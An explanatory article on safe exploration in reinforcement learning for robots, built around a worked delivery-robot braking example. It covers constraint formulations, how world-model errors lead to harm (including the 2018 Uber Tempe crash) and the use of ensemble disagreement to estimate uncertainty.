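# Safe exploration by robots with incomplete or inconsistent world models

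## What safe exploration asks of a robot

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receives a number, the reward, that scores how each action went. The system has to try actions whose outcomes it can't yet predict in order to learn what they do. Exploring safely means staying within set limits during learning as well as afterward. Limits during learning matter little for a program learning a video game, because it can restart after a loss, but a robot can break or hurt people nearby while it learns.

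An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to avatars and smart glasses, but excludes drones that a person steers or that follow a fixed program. The first definition is more useful for questions of physical safety, because an avatar has no physical body that can fall.

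### A robot, a corridor and a stairwell

The following example is constructed, though its physics is ordinary. A delivery robot drives along a corridor at 2 m/s towards an open stairwell. When it starts to brake, it has 0.8 m left. How far it slides depends on the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest braking force the floor can supply divided by the robot's weight. The robot has to lose its kinetic energy, ½mv², and friction at full braking removes μmg of it per metre, with g = 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels, and the stopping distance is

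$$s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

Nobody has measured the grip of this floor. It may be any of three values:

| Friction μ | Stopping distance | Result with 0.8 m available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 m | over the edge, 0.22 m short of room |
| 0.4 | 0.51 m | stops with 0.29 m to spare |
| 0.6 | 0.34 m | stops with 0.46 m to spare |

A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict the result of an action. In the corridor example, it is one formula and a guess at μ; in many current robots, it is a neural network trained on recorded motion. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, for instance "brake fully once the stairwell is 0.8 m away". Following a policy step by step produces a rollout. A rollout can be real, with the robot braking in the corridor, or predicted, with a computer working out the same steps in the model. This difference is central to safe exploration because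 a real fall down the stairs would destroy the robot, while predicting one takes only a little computing time.

Exploration means taking an action that does not look best on current information but teaches the agent something. For example, the robot could tap its brakes ten metres before the stairwell, which would take an extra second but give a reading of μ. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every interaction as exploratory, because uncertain dynamics make the consequences of any action uncertain. On that view, a robot doing its ordinary rounds is also exploring, even if nobody planned it.

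The missing value of μ is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. Now let the robot brake a hundred times on the same floor. The stopping points will still scatter by some centimetres, because of dust and the bounce of the wheels, and another hundred stops will not make the scatter any smaller. That remainder is aleatoric uncertainty, chance in the world itself. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the two apart in one equation,

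$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step t (say, position and speed), $a_t$ the action, f the unknown dynamics and $\omega_t$ random noise of fixed variance. Their estimate of f after n episodes carries an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n$, which further data can bring down. Where the border runs depends on what the agent measures. Give the robot a moisture sensor, and some of what looked like chance becomes something it can learn.

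### Why the model stays incomplete

A model is incomplete if it lacks a variable, an object, a rule or data about some range of situations. By that standard every robot's model is incomplete, if only because the world is too large to model in full. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) proposes defining a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources, and such a compression leaves things out by design.

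Safety can also depend on hidden state, which the robot can't observe directly. A camera records a floor's shine but not its grip, and it can't see the cleaner who mopped around the corner ten minutes ago. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, mention the weight of an unknown payload as another example. Even correct measurements go out of date as tyres harden and wax wears off. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that the rare faults that matter most may never occur in a fixed body of training data.

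A robot's safety is harder to judge in unfamiliar conditions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a vehicle that engineers have validated under particular weather and sensing conditions. If visibility drops or road conditions fall outside the expected range, good predictions under the old conditions do not show whether the vehicle is still safe.

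Keeping the robot in the garage won't make its model good enough, because the missing data describe what this body does in this building, and the robot can produce them only by acting there. A simulator helps, but someone has to choose its value for the friction coefficient μ. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that even if a sufficiently general agent is trained entirely in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, it will still meet novel situations out in the world, where it will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

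### What a body changes

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe this as any mistake being forgivable eventually. Software can often satisfy this assumption, but physical robots cannot. Their counter-example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash, and they argue that most physical systems would break before an ordinary exploration algorithm had explored much. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a simulated rover near a crater that it can enter but never leave, which would end the experiment even if the rover were undamaged. Plaut and colleagues apply the point to learning theory, where an algorithm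 may do badly for a while because it can make up for it later. They note that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is δ-safe if, whenever somebody stops the experiment, a return policy exists that brings the agent back with probability at least δ. A single return policy must work well enough across the models the agent still considers possible. For example, if the way back is through either the left door or the right one, and the data do not show which, the policy may not be δ-safe even though a way back certainly exists.

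A program can also pause indefinitely between two moves, but a robot moving at 2 m/s without braking covers its last 0.8 m in 0.4 seconds, and any computation or call for human help has to fit into that time. Some published methods assume there is no such limit. Wendl and colleagues point to one that needs a manual reset of the system at every time step and another that relies on an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state.

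Resets also take human labour. In the usual formal set-up, an episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the next one begins from a fresh starting state. In a building, a person has to return the robot to that state, for example by carrying it back up the stairs.

### The problem as stated in 2016

Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. still cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, when they introduce safe exploration. Its section on safe exploration starts from the exploration rules then common. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks a random action. R-max treats anything the agent has not yet tried as if it gave the highest possible reward. Neither rule accounts for danger, and R-max would even draw a robot toward an unvisited stairwell. More purposeful strategies could do greater harm, since a bad plan followed consistently can be worse than scattered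 random moves.

Engineers at the time hard-coded robots to avoid known dangers. When a helicopter learning to fly came too close to the ground, for example, a fixed routine took over and gained height. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* grants that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. But a machine that runs a power grid or searches a disaster site can fail in too many ways to list in advance.

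The alternatives it sketches are still relevant. One is to let the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, like a quadcopter high above the ground. Another is to permit a dive as long as a trusted policy could still pull out of it. A third is to ask a person before each risky action, though the agent may act too often or too fast for a person to judge. The main gap in 2016 was evidence on large neural networks and real machines. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. now report experiments on hardware.

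### The limit in symbols

Researchers commonly write the task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Besides the reward r, each step carries a cost c, which measures harm or danger. For a policy π and dynamics f, Vignola and colleagues define the expected totals over an episode of T steps as

$$J_r(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t, a_t)\right], \qquad J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, a_t)\right],$$

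with $x_t$ for the state. Writing $f^*$ for the true dynamics, which the agent does not have, the task is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d.$$

For the delivery robot, r might count parcels delivered on time, c might count falls, and d is the most harm that somebody has decided to accept.

So far this constrains only the policy that comes out at the end. An algorithm could send the robot down the stairs forty times, learn from it, and then hand over a policy that respects the budget perfectly. Safe exploration adds that the policy $\pi_n$ which the robot follows in episode n must satisfy

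$$J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \quad \text{for every } n.$$

For Wendl and colleagues, the crux is that poor performance during learning is tolerable but breaking the safety limit is not. Vignola and colleagues observe that many well-known algorithms for CMDPs meet the limit only by the end of learning and may break it before then. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an agent without a model has to learn safety by trial and error, so early violations are to be expected.

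The expectation in $J_c$ averages over starting states and noise under the one true $f^*$, not over the agent's uncertainty about $f^*$. If the floor really has μ = 0.2, a robot that brakes 0.8 m from the stairs at 2 m/s falls about once per attempt on average, even though two other floors were possible as far as it knew. The budget d allows for occasional falls caused by noise or an unlucky starting state, but the agent's ignorance has to be handled some other way.

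Moldovan and Abbeel's definition also averages over the robot's uncertainty. If each value of μ is equally likely, the braking policy passes at a safety level of 0.6, even though it always fails on one of the floors. Moldovan and Abbeel do warn against the cruder shortcut of judging safety on the average model. At the average friction of 0.4, the robot stops after 0.51 m, and the average of the three stopping distances is 0.62 m. Both distances are well under the available 0.8 m, but the robot still falls down the stairs on one of the three floors.

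### Limits on totals and limits on single states

A limit d on expected total cost is an odd safety requirement for a robot near a stairwell, because it can permit falls, and how many it permits depends on how engineers count the cost. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and engineers assign a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends past the edge. A robot that goes over halfway through accumulates a cost of 50, so with d = 0.5, a policy that does this in one episode out of a hundred complies. If the engineers instead assign a cost of 1 to the fall itself, the same limit allows the robot to fall in half of its episodes.

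Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the limit. The contrast shows in three of them (here h counts steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight):

| Kind of limit | Formula | What it rules out in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h,a_h)] \le d$ | too much harm on average over episodes |
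| Joint chance | $\mathbb{P}[\,s_h \text{ unsafe for some } h\,] \le \delta$ | a fall in more than a fraction δ of episodes |
| Every step, with certainty | $\mathbb{P}[c(s_h,a_h) \le d] = 1$ for all h | any step whose cost exceeds d |

The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on that number, without discounting, also caps the probability. That cap can be very loose, though. In the example above, it guarantees only that the chance of a fall is at most 0.5, although the policy falls one time in a hundred. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, and they extend an earlier method for expected totals to handle collision probabilities directly.

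Limits on expected total cost remain popular largely because they are convenient. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so optimising a weighted sum of the two is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Joint chance limits are much harder to optimise, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work approximates them. The strictest limit fits the hazard best but is the hardest to meet because, as Moldovan and Abbeel note, in most environments some very unlikely sequence of events could break the system whatever the policy. Nonetheless, according to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studies of planetary exploration and healthcare typically impose a limit at every step, including during training.

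A limit on single states must also exclude states that make a later violation unavoidable. On the slippery floor, a robot moving toward the edge at 2 m/s from 0.8 m away has not yet crossed it, but can no longer brake in time.

### Why safety needs a starting assumption

None of this explains how the robot could meet such a limit in its first episode. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the obstacle by asking how one can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

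A robot that makes no assumptions about its world cannot guarantee that it will explore safely. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has seen tells them apart. A rule that always picks the right action in this world will always pick the wrong one in a second world that is identical except that the two outcomes are swapped. Tossing a coin gives the agent a one-half chance of the bad outcome in either world, and no rule can guarantee a lower chance in both.

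Sridharan and Yoo put the same thing in terms of sets. Let a safety function g, unknown to the agent, be at most zero for safe actions, and let G be all the versions of g that the data so far do not rule out. The agent can certify an action a only if

$$\max_{g \in G}\, g(a) \le 0,$$

that is, only if a is safe under every remaining version. Before any data, and with no restriction on what g may look like, G contains for each action some version that makes it deadly. The certified set is then empty, and standing still is not in it either (for a drone in the air, cutting the motors is no safe default). They conclude that learning without violations is impossible unless somebody hands the agent an initial set of safe actions.

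Even that may not be enough. A delivery robot whose only certified action is to stay parked is safe but will never learn anything about μ. Sridharan and Yoo give a lower bound showing that when safe actions reveal too little about the other actions, no safe algorithm can close the gap to the best safe choice, however long it runs.

The assumption of a safe start takes different forms. Vignola and colleagues assume that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a nominal model, and that at least one policy stays below the cost budget, with a margin, for every model within that distance. Wendl and colleagues start from a conservative policy obtained from old data or a simulator. Without a safe start, the method of Mestres and colleagues reduces the violation over successive updates, so the early updates break the limit.

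A robot can also ask for outside help, but this is less useful than it sounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues (2025) show that an agent can ask less and less often and still perform nearly as well as the mentor, but they have to assume that knowledge carries over between similar states. For the delivery robot, this would mean assuming that floors that look alike have similar grip, which a thin film of water can make false.

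The impossibility applies only to an agent with no prior knowledge, and a little knowledge can help a lot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer. In the corridor, the robot needs a lower bound on the friction coefficient μ. The stopping distance v²/(2μg) grows without limit as μ approaches zero, so without a lower bound no speed is safe at any distance from the stairs. If μ is at least 0.2, a robot moving at 2 m/s stops within 1.02 m, and an engineer can plan around that distance. The bound has to come from somewhere other than the robot's own experience of this floor. If a spilled drink lowers μ to 0.1, the stopping distance becomes 2.04 m, and nothing in the original calculation shows that the bound is wrong.

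## How a wrong world model leads to harm

A spilled drink that lowers μ to 0.1 makes the delivery robot's model wrong, but the robot falls only if it then brakes too late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, write the path from error to harm as a chain:

$$\text{source} \to \text{situation} \to \text{forecast} \to \text{cost} \to \text{ranking} \to \text{action} \to \text{harm} \to \text{new data}$$

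An error might start with a spill that distorts the robot's estimate of its current situation. The error can then pass into the robot's forecast, its estimate of how unsafe each plan is, and the planner's ranking of the plans. A changed ranking can lead the robot to take a different action and cause harm. The action also affects the data the robot learns from next, so one mistake can corrupt later versions of the model. Some accidents don't involve every step.

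Many prediction errors don't change how a robot ranks its plans. If a robot has 0.8 m to stop before an edge, and its model predicts a stopping distance of 0.34 m when the actual distance is 0.51 m, the model is off by 17 cm but the robot still stops in time. If the model predicts 0.79 m and the actual distance is 0.81 m, the error is only 2 cm but the robot goes over the edge. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan counts as feasible. A low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence of safety.

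They attribute a failure to the first thing relevant to safety that went wrong. If a robot never practised braking on wet floors, the cause is missing data, even though the problem only becomes visible later, in a bad forecast and a bad plan.

### Missing data

A model needs training data on the actions whose results it will be used to predict, and a large dataset may not contain any. If a robot always coasted to a stop, ten thousand camera images of the corridor won't show what happens when it brakes hard.

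Suppose the floor has a friction coefficient of 0.2 and the robot has practised braking only at speeds between 0.5 and 1 m/s. Its model is a straight line through the stopping distances at those two speeds, 0.06 m and 0.25 m. The true curve is quadratic, but the line is never more than 1.6 cm off within the practised range, and normal variation between stops would hide an error that small. At 2 m/s the line predicts a stopping distance of 0.64 m, but the true distance is 1.02 m, so the robot travels 38 cm further than predicted and falls.

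The model can also be confident about this. If its error bar comes from the practised stops, it will report 0.64 m give or take a couple of centimetres, and a planner has no reason to doubt a number like that. Wang and colleagues treat false confidence as a fault separate from the wrong prediction, since a model that reported a wide error bar at 2 m/s would at least have given the planner a warning. (Disagreement between several trained models is one way to get such a warning.)

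A robot can leave the conditions it was trained in even if the building stays the same. For example, a robot rewarded for fast deliveries will learn to arrive at the stairwell at speeds it never practised. The building can also change, as when somebody waxes the floor. The experiments that Wang and colleagues review show that model error varies with the training conditions, but not how often real training sets lack the dangerous cases.

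### Missing variables

More data corrects the straight-line model, because a few stops at 2 m/s would show that it is wrong. More data doesn't help when the model has no term for a factor that affects the outcome.

Let the floor be dry nine times out of ten, with μ = 0.6, and wet the tenth time, with μ = 0.2. A model without a variable for wetness learns one average stopping distance, 0.41 m. Another thousand stops will make that average more precise, while the wet floor still needs 1.02 m. To this model the occasional long slide looks like chance. (If wetness also affects how the robot drives, the data can mislead in a further way, which needs a causal model to untangle.)

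*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes harms caused by gaps in a robot's world model. Its main example is a self-driving car that engineers have tested carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but that drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. The car doesn't slow down because its model penalises lost time but not splashing pedestrians. The paper also cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house, and one in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor.

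They give three reasons why designers leave such knowledge out: side effects are hard to foresee, the place of use differs from the place of testing, and people's preferences are hard to write down. The problem with hair, for instance, was discovered only once the vacuum cleaners were in use in Asia, where more people lie on the floor. Missing knowledge can also make a machine too cautious. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road because their software didn't include the fact that gulls move when a car edges forward.

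The puddle example may not involve a faulty world model. A car might predict the splash perfectly and still drive on because nobody assigned a penalty to splashing. Wang and colleagues would call this a faulty objective, whereas Saisubramanian and colleagues blame the limited scope of the agent's model. The distinction affects the repair, because better physics won't help a car that already predicts the splash. Saisubramanian and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that sees the scratch it has left on a wall but has no information that scratches are bad.

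One fix they describe uses people's feedback to add a penalty for the side effect. The robot then avoids the side effect as long as this worsens its main task performance by no more than a set amount. They say this is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because the robot still puts its main task first.

A model can also lose a variable after the sensors have recorded it. Many learned models compress camera images into a short internal description, the latent space, and training keeps whatever helps to predict the reward or reconstruct the image. A faint sheen on the floor may help with neither, so the model may discard it. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a feature irrelevant to reward is also irrelevant to safety.

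### Compounding error

To predict several steps ahead, a model usually takes its own last prediction as the starting point for the next one. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the predicted and the true state after t steps, ε the largest new error the model makes in one step, and L the factor by which one step can stretch a gap that already exists. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

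when $e_0 = 0$ and L is not 1. For L = 1 the bound is simply Tε. With a new error of 1 cm per step, the bound comes to:

| Stretch factor L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 57.3 cm | 11.6 m |

These are worst cases. Random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction at every step do not.

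In the corridor example, the model's error can look harmless after a single step. Suppose the true friction coefficient is 0.2, but the model uses 0.3 and predicts in steps of 0.1 s. The robot brakes fully from 2 m/s. After one step, the predicted position is off by 5 mm, an error small enough to pass most tests. But the predicted speed is also off by about 0.1 m/s, which affects every later position. After five steps, the position error is 12 cm. The model predicts that the robot will stop after 0.68 m, within the available 0.8 m, but it actually needs 1.02 m.

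New measurements normally limit this kind of error, since the robot can restart its prediction from its measured state. Here they come too late to help, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can when the speedometer reads 1.02 m/s half a second into the stop, instead of the predicted 0.53 m/s.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding error among the field's persistent challenges. A common response is to keep predicted rollouts short. Wang and colleagues point out that a short rollout can be accurate and still miss a danger beyond its end. For example, if a robot moving at 2 m/s predicts only 0.3 s ahead, its prediction covers 0.6 m and misses a stairwell 0.8 m away.

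### Model exploitation

The model errors described so far exist regardless of what the robot does. Planning can make their effects worse. A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it is more likely to choose a plan whose outcome the model overestimates.

Suppose the robot compares 100 plans for getting past the stairwell. Each plan's score is the number of seconds it saves, minus 1,000 if the robot falls. The model correctly scores 99 of the plans between 0 and 5. The remaining plan cuts the corner at speed and ends in a fall, but the model doesn't predict the fall and scores the plan 8. A robot that picked plans at random would choose this one 1 per cent of the time, but the planner always chooses it because it has the highest score.

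Even small, unbiased prediction errors can lead a robot to choose a harmful plan. Suppose a robot compares 100 plans, all of which would carry it 5 cm over an edge, and its model predicts each plan's final distance from the edge with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The largest of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 25 cm, so the best-looking plan appears to stop about 20 cm short of the edge. Searching more plans makes the winning prediction more optimistic, since the largest error averages 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 3.2 with 1,000. In real models, similar plans have correlated errors, which weakens this effect but doesn't reduce any error that all the plans share.

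This is also why good average test results are weak evidence here. A model's error bars may be right on average over all plans but far too narrow for the few plans that a planner selects. Wang and colleagues note this gap and cite research which found that a model that is accurate one step ahead does not necessarily produce good control. They also distinguish two failures that look alike from outside. In one, the model makes a wrong prediction without flagging it as unreliable. In the other, the model flags the prediction but the planner does not use the flag, so a better model would not have helped.

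### Inconsistent predictions

Predictions can also contradict one another. In the corridor, a formula that calculates stopping distance from the robot's speed might give 1.02 m, while a step-by-step simulation gives 0.68 m. If the planner uses only the simulation, the robot brakes too late, even though the formula gave the correct distance. A single model can also break physical law. For instance, if an obstacle vanishes between two frames of predicted video, the planner treats the path as clear.

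Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, looked for such faults in existing systems. For video prediction they tested three driving models (Panacea, Vista and MagicDriveDiT), two general video generators (Cosmos and Open-Sora Plan) and This&That, which generates scenes of a robot arm at work. They sorted the faults, which they call pathologies, into five classes:

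- poor visual quality, such as a truck with an impossible shape
- inconsistency over time, such as a car that suddenly appears from behind a truck
- broken traffic rules
- broken physics, such as traffic lights floating in the air
- failure to follow the given instruction or other input

Two AI models, one trained to judge generated videos and one general model prompted to do a similar job, scored the results from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning realistic. The six averages ranged from 2.3 for Vista to 2.7 for MagicDriveDiT. Consistency over time was the lowest or joint lowest score for every video generator, between 1.8 and 2.2. Baraldi and colleagues expected longer videos to do worse because errors propagate, but their comparison can't show whether length lowered the scores, since the generators also differed in resolution and in how much input they received. They acknowledge that human judges would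 have been more reliable.

For control they used similar classes, plus one for faulty grasps. They ran three robot systems in simulation, first on example tasks and then on new instructions such as placing an object beside another one instead of on it:

| System and tasks | Number of tasks | Moved the right object | Put it on target | Grasped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, examples | 288 | 47.9% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
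| Octo, new instructions | 75 | 16% | 0% | 9.3% |
| RT-1-X, examples | 119 | 16.5% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| RT-1-X, new instructions | 75 | 29.3% | 4% | 14.7% |
| RoboGen, examples | 4 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| RoboGen, new instructions | 7 | 100% | 71% | 14% |

RoboGen, which uses a language model to set up tasks and rewards in a simulator, broke physical constraints in five of its eleven tasks (45.5 per cent), often several times in one task. The rate for Octo and RT-1-X was 5 per cent. RoboGen's rate is rough because it comes from so few tasks. Baraldi and colleagues describe faults in the review's three driving controllers (MILE, CTG++ and LCTGen) but give no rates. In one case, two cars steered by separate copies of MILE collided.

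The table is weaker evidence about world models than it looks. Octo and RT-1-X turn an image and an instruction into movements. Under the definition Wang and colleagues use, they are policies, because a world model has to predict what an action will lead to. The robots misread instructions and fumbled grasps, but the results don't show whether wrong predictions were to blame. The video scores measure predictions, but nobody acted on those videos, so the scores don't measure how often a wrong prediction leads to a crash. The systems date from 2022 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

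### A crash with a full record

Wang and colleagues find that studies of real machines often lack the intermediate records needed to tell a bad prediction from a bad objective or late braking. Such records do exist for a fatal crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

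The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The problem was what the software could represent. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet (116 m) away. It could still have predicted from her movement that she was crossing if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

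The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched between the two several times. In the last 2.6 seconds, it changed her class to a bicycle, back to an unknown object, and to a bicycle again. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her past positions, and it treated any object without past positions or a goal as standing still. Whenever a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

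| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | still, partly in the car's way |
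| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The braking calculation used for the corridor shows that the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted the collision earlier. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and built it up gradually, so the car needed roughly 42 m to stop from about 45 mph. It was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, but only about 22 m away when the software predicted a collision.

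Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the software was designed not to brake fully if doing so would only make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

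The prediction was wrong because the software lacked the rule about pedestrians and discarded the object's history, but the NTSB found that other factors also contributed to the death. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the one who remained, and the NTSB criticised its safety culture. The NTSB also found that the woman had crossed unsafely and unlawfully, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In Uber's own simulation of the scene, a later version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her, and it braked in time.

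A more recent failure happened even though the software had represented the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles and, until it has a final fix, restricts driving when and where faster roads are more likely to flood. The report leaves the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the danger or predicted it correctly and drove on regardless.

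## Ensembles: using disagreement to measure ignorance

A robot can't compare a prediction with the real outcome before it acts, but it can compare several predictions with each other. An ensemble is a group of models of the same kind that engineers train separately on the same task. If the members predict much the same outcome, the training data was probably sufficient to determine it, whereas widely different predictions show that the data was insufficient. The spread of the predictions, or disagreement, therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty.

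Suppose the delivery robot has three models of its brakes, with learned friction values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They predict stopping distances from 2 m/s of 1.02 m, 0.51 m and 0.34 m. The mean is 0.62 m and the standard deviation is 0.29 m. A planner that uses only the mean accepts the stop, because 0.62 m is less than the available 0.8 m. One standard deviation above the mean is 0.91 m, which is past the edge, so a planner that adds this margin brakes earlier.

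### How the members come to differ

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard ensemble design for robots that measure their own position and speed. Each member of the ensemble is a neural network with its own random starting weights and its own dataset. To make each dataset, engineers pick recorded steps at random, putting each one back before picking the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some steps appear several times and others not at all, so each member is trained on average on about 63 per cent of the original steps.

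Given a state and an action, member k outputs a bell curve for the next state, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the recorded outcome was y, training usually minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma_k^2.$$

The first term is large when the prediction error is much larger than the predicted noise. The second term grows with the predicted noise, so a member can't avoid a penalty by always predicting very high noise.

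At speeds where the robot has braked hundreds of times, all members have seen nearly the same outcomes, and any member that predicted something else would have a high loss. At speeds the robot has never tried, the loss doesn't constrain the predictions. They depend on the starting weights and the sample of stops, both of which differ between members. Once the robot collects data at those speeds, the predictions converge.

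All of this requires members that are flexible enough to differ. Take the floor with μ = 0.2 and an ensemble of straight lines, each fitted to a resample of 20 practice stops between 0.5 and 1 m/s, with about 1 cm of random scatter per stop. In the middle of the practised range, the lines differ by about 2 mm. At 2 m/s they differ by about 2 cm, so disagreement does rise outside the data. But every line predicts roughly 0.63 m, and the robot needs 1.02 m. The error is about twenty times the disagreement, because none of the lines can bend. Frauenknecht and colleagues accordingly treat epistemic uncertainty as a sign of model error only if the model has enough capacity. (Members of one kind can share other mistakes too.)

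### Splitting the variance

An ensemble of K members gives two kinds of spread, the noise each member predicts and the distance between their means. The total variance of the combined prediction is the sum of the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k.$$

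If each of the robot's three models predicts a stopping point with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the first term is 0.0009 m² and the second is 0.083 m². Uncertainty about the floor's friction therefore accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. Suppose the robot then taps its brakes well away from the stairs, and the three friction estimates move to 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21. The predicted stopping distances become 1.07 m, 1.02 m and 0.97 m, and the standard deviation among them is 4 cm. Each model's own standard deviation is still 3 cm, but all three now put the stopping distance above the available 0.8 m.

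The split between epistemic uncertainty and noise is misleading when the models lack a relevant variable. On the floor that is wet one time in ten, models without a variable for wetness all converge on the same average stopping distance, with noise of about 0.20 m. Their disagreement shrinks towards zero, so a planner that uses only the epistemic term gets no warning when the floor is wet.

### Disagreement as a reward

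A robot should go where its models disagree if the goal is to learn, and avoid those places if the goal is to stay safe. Influential versions of both approaches appeared in 2020.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, presented Plan2Explore, which pays the agent for disagreement instead of for a task:

$$D(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2.$$

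Plan2Explore builds on Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on rollouts predicted in a latent space. Five small networks predict the next image in compressed form, and the variance of their predictions is the reward. The agent looks for plans that lead to high disagreement, carries them out, retrains on the new data and repeats the process. Earlier curiosity methods often computed novelty only after the agent had reached a state, when it was no longer new.

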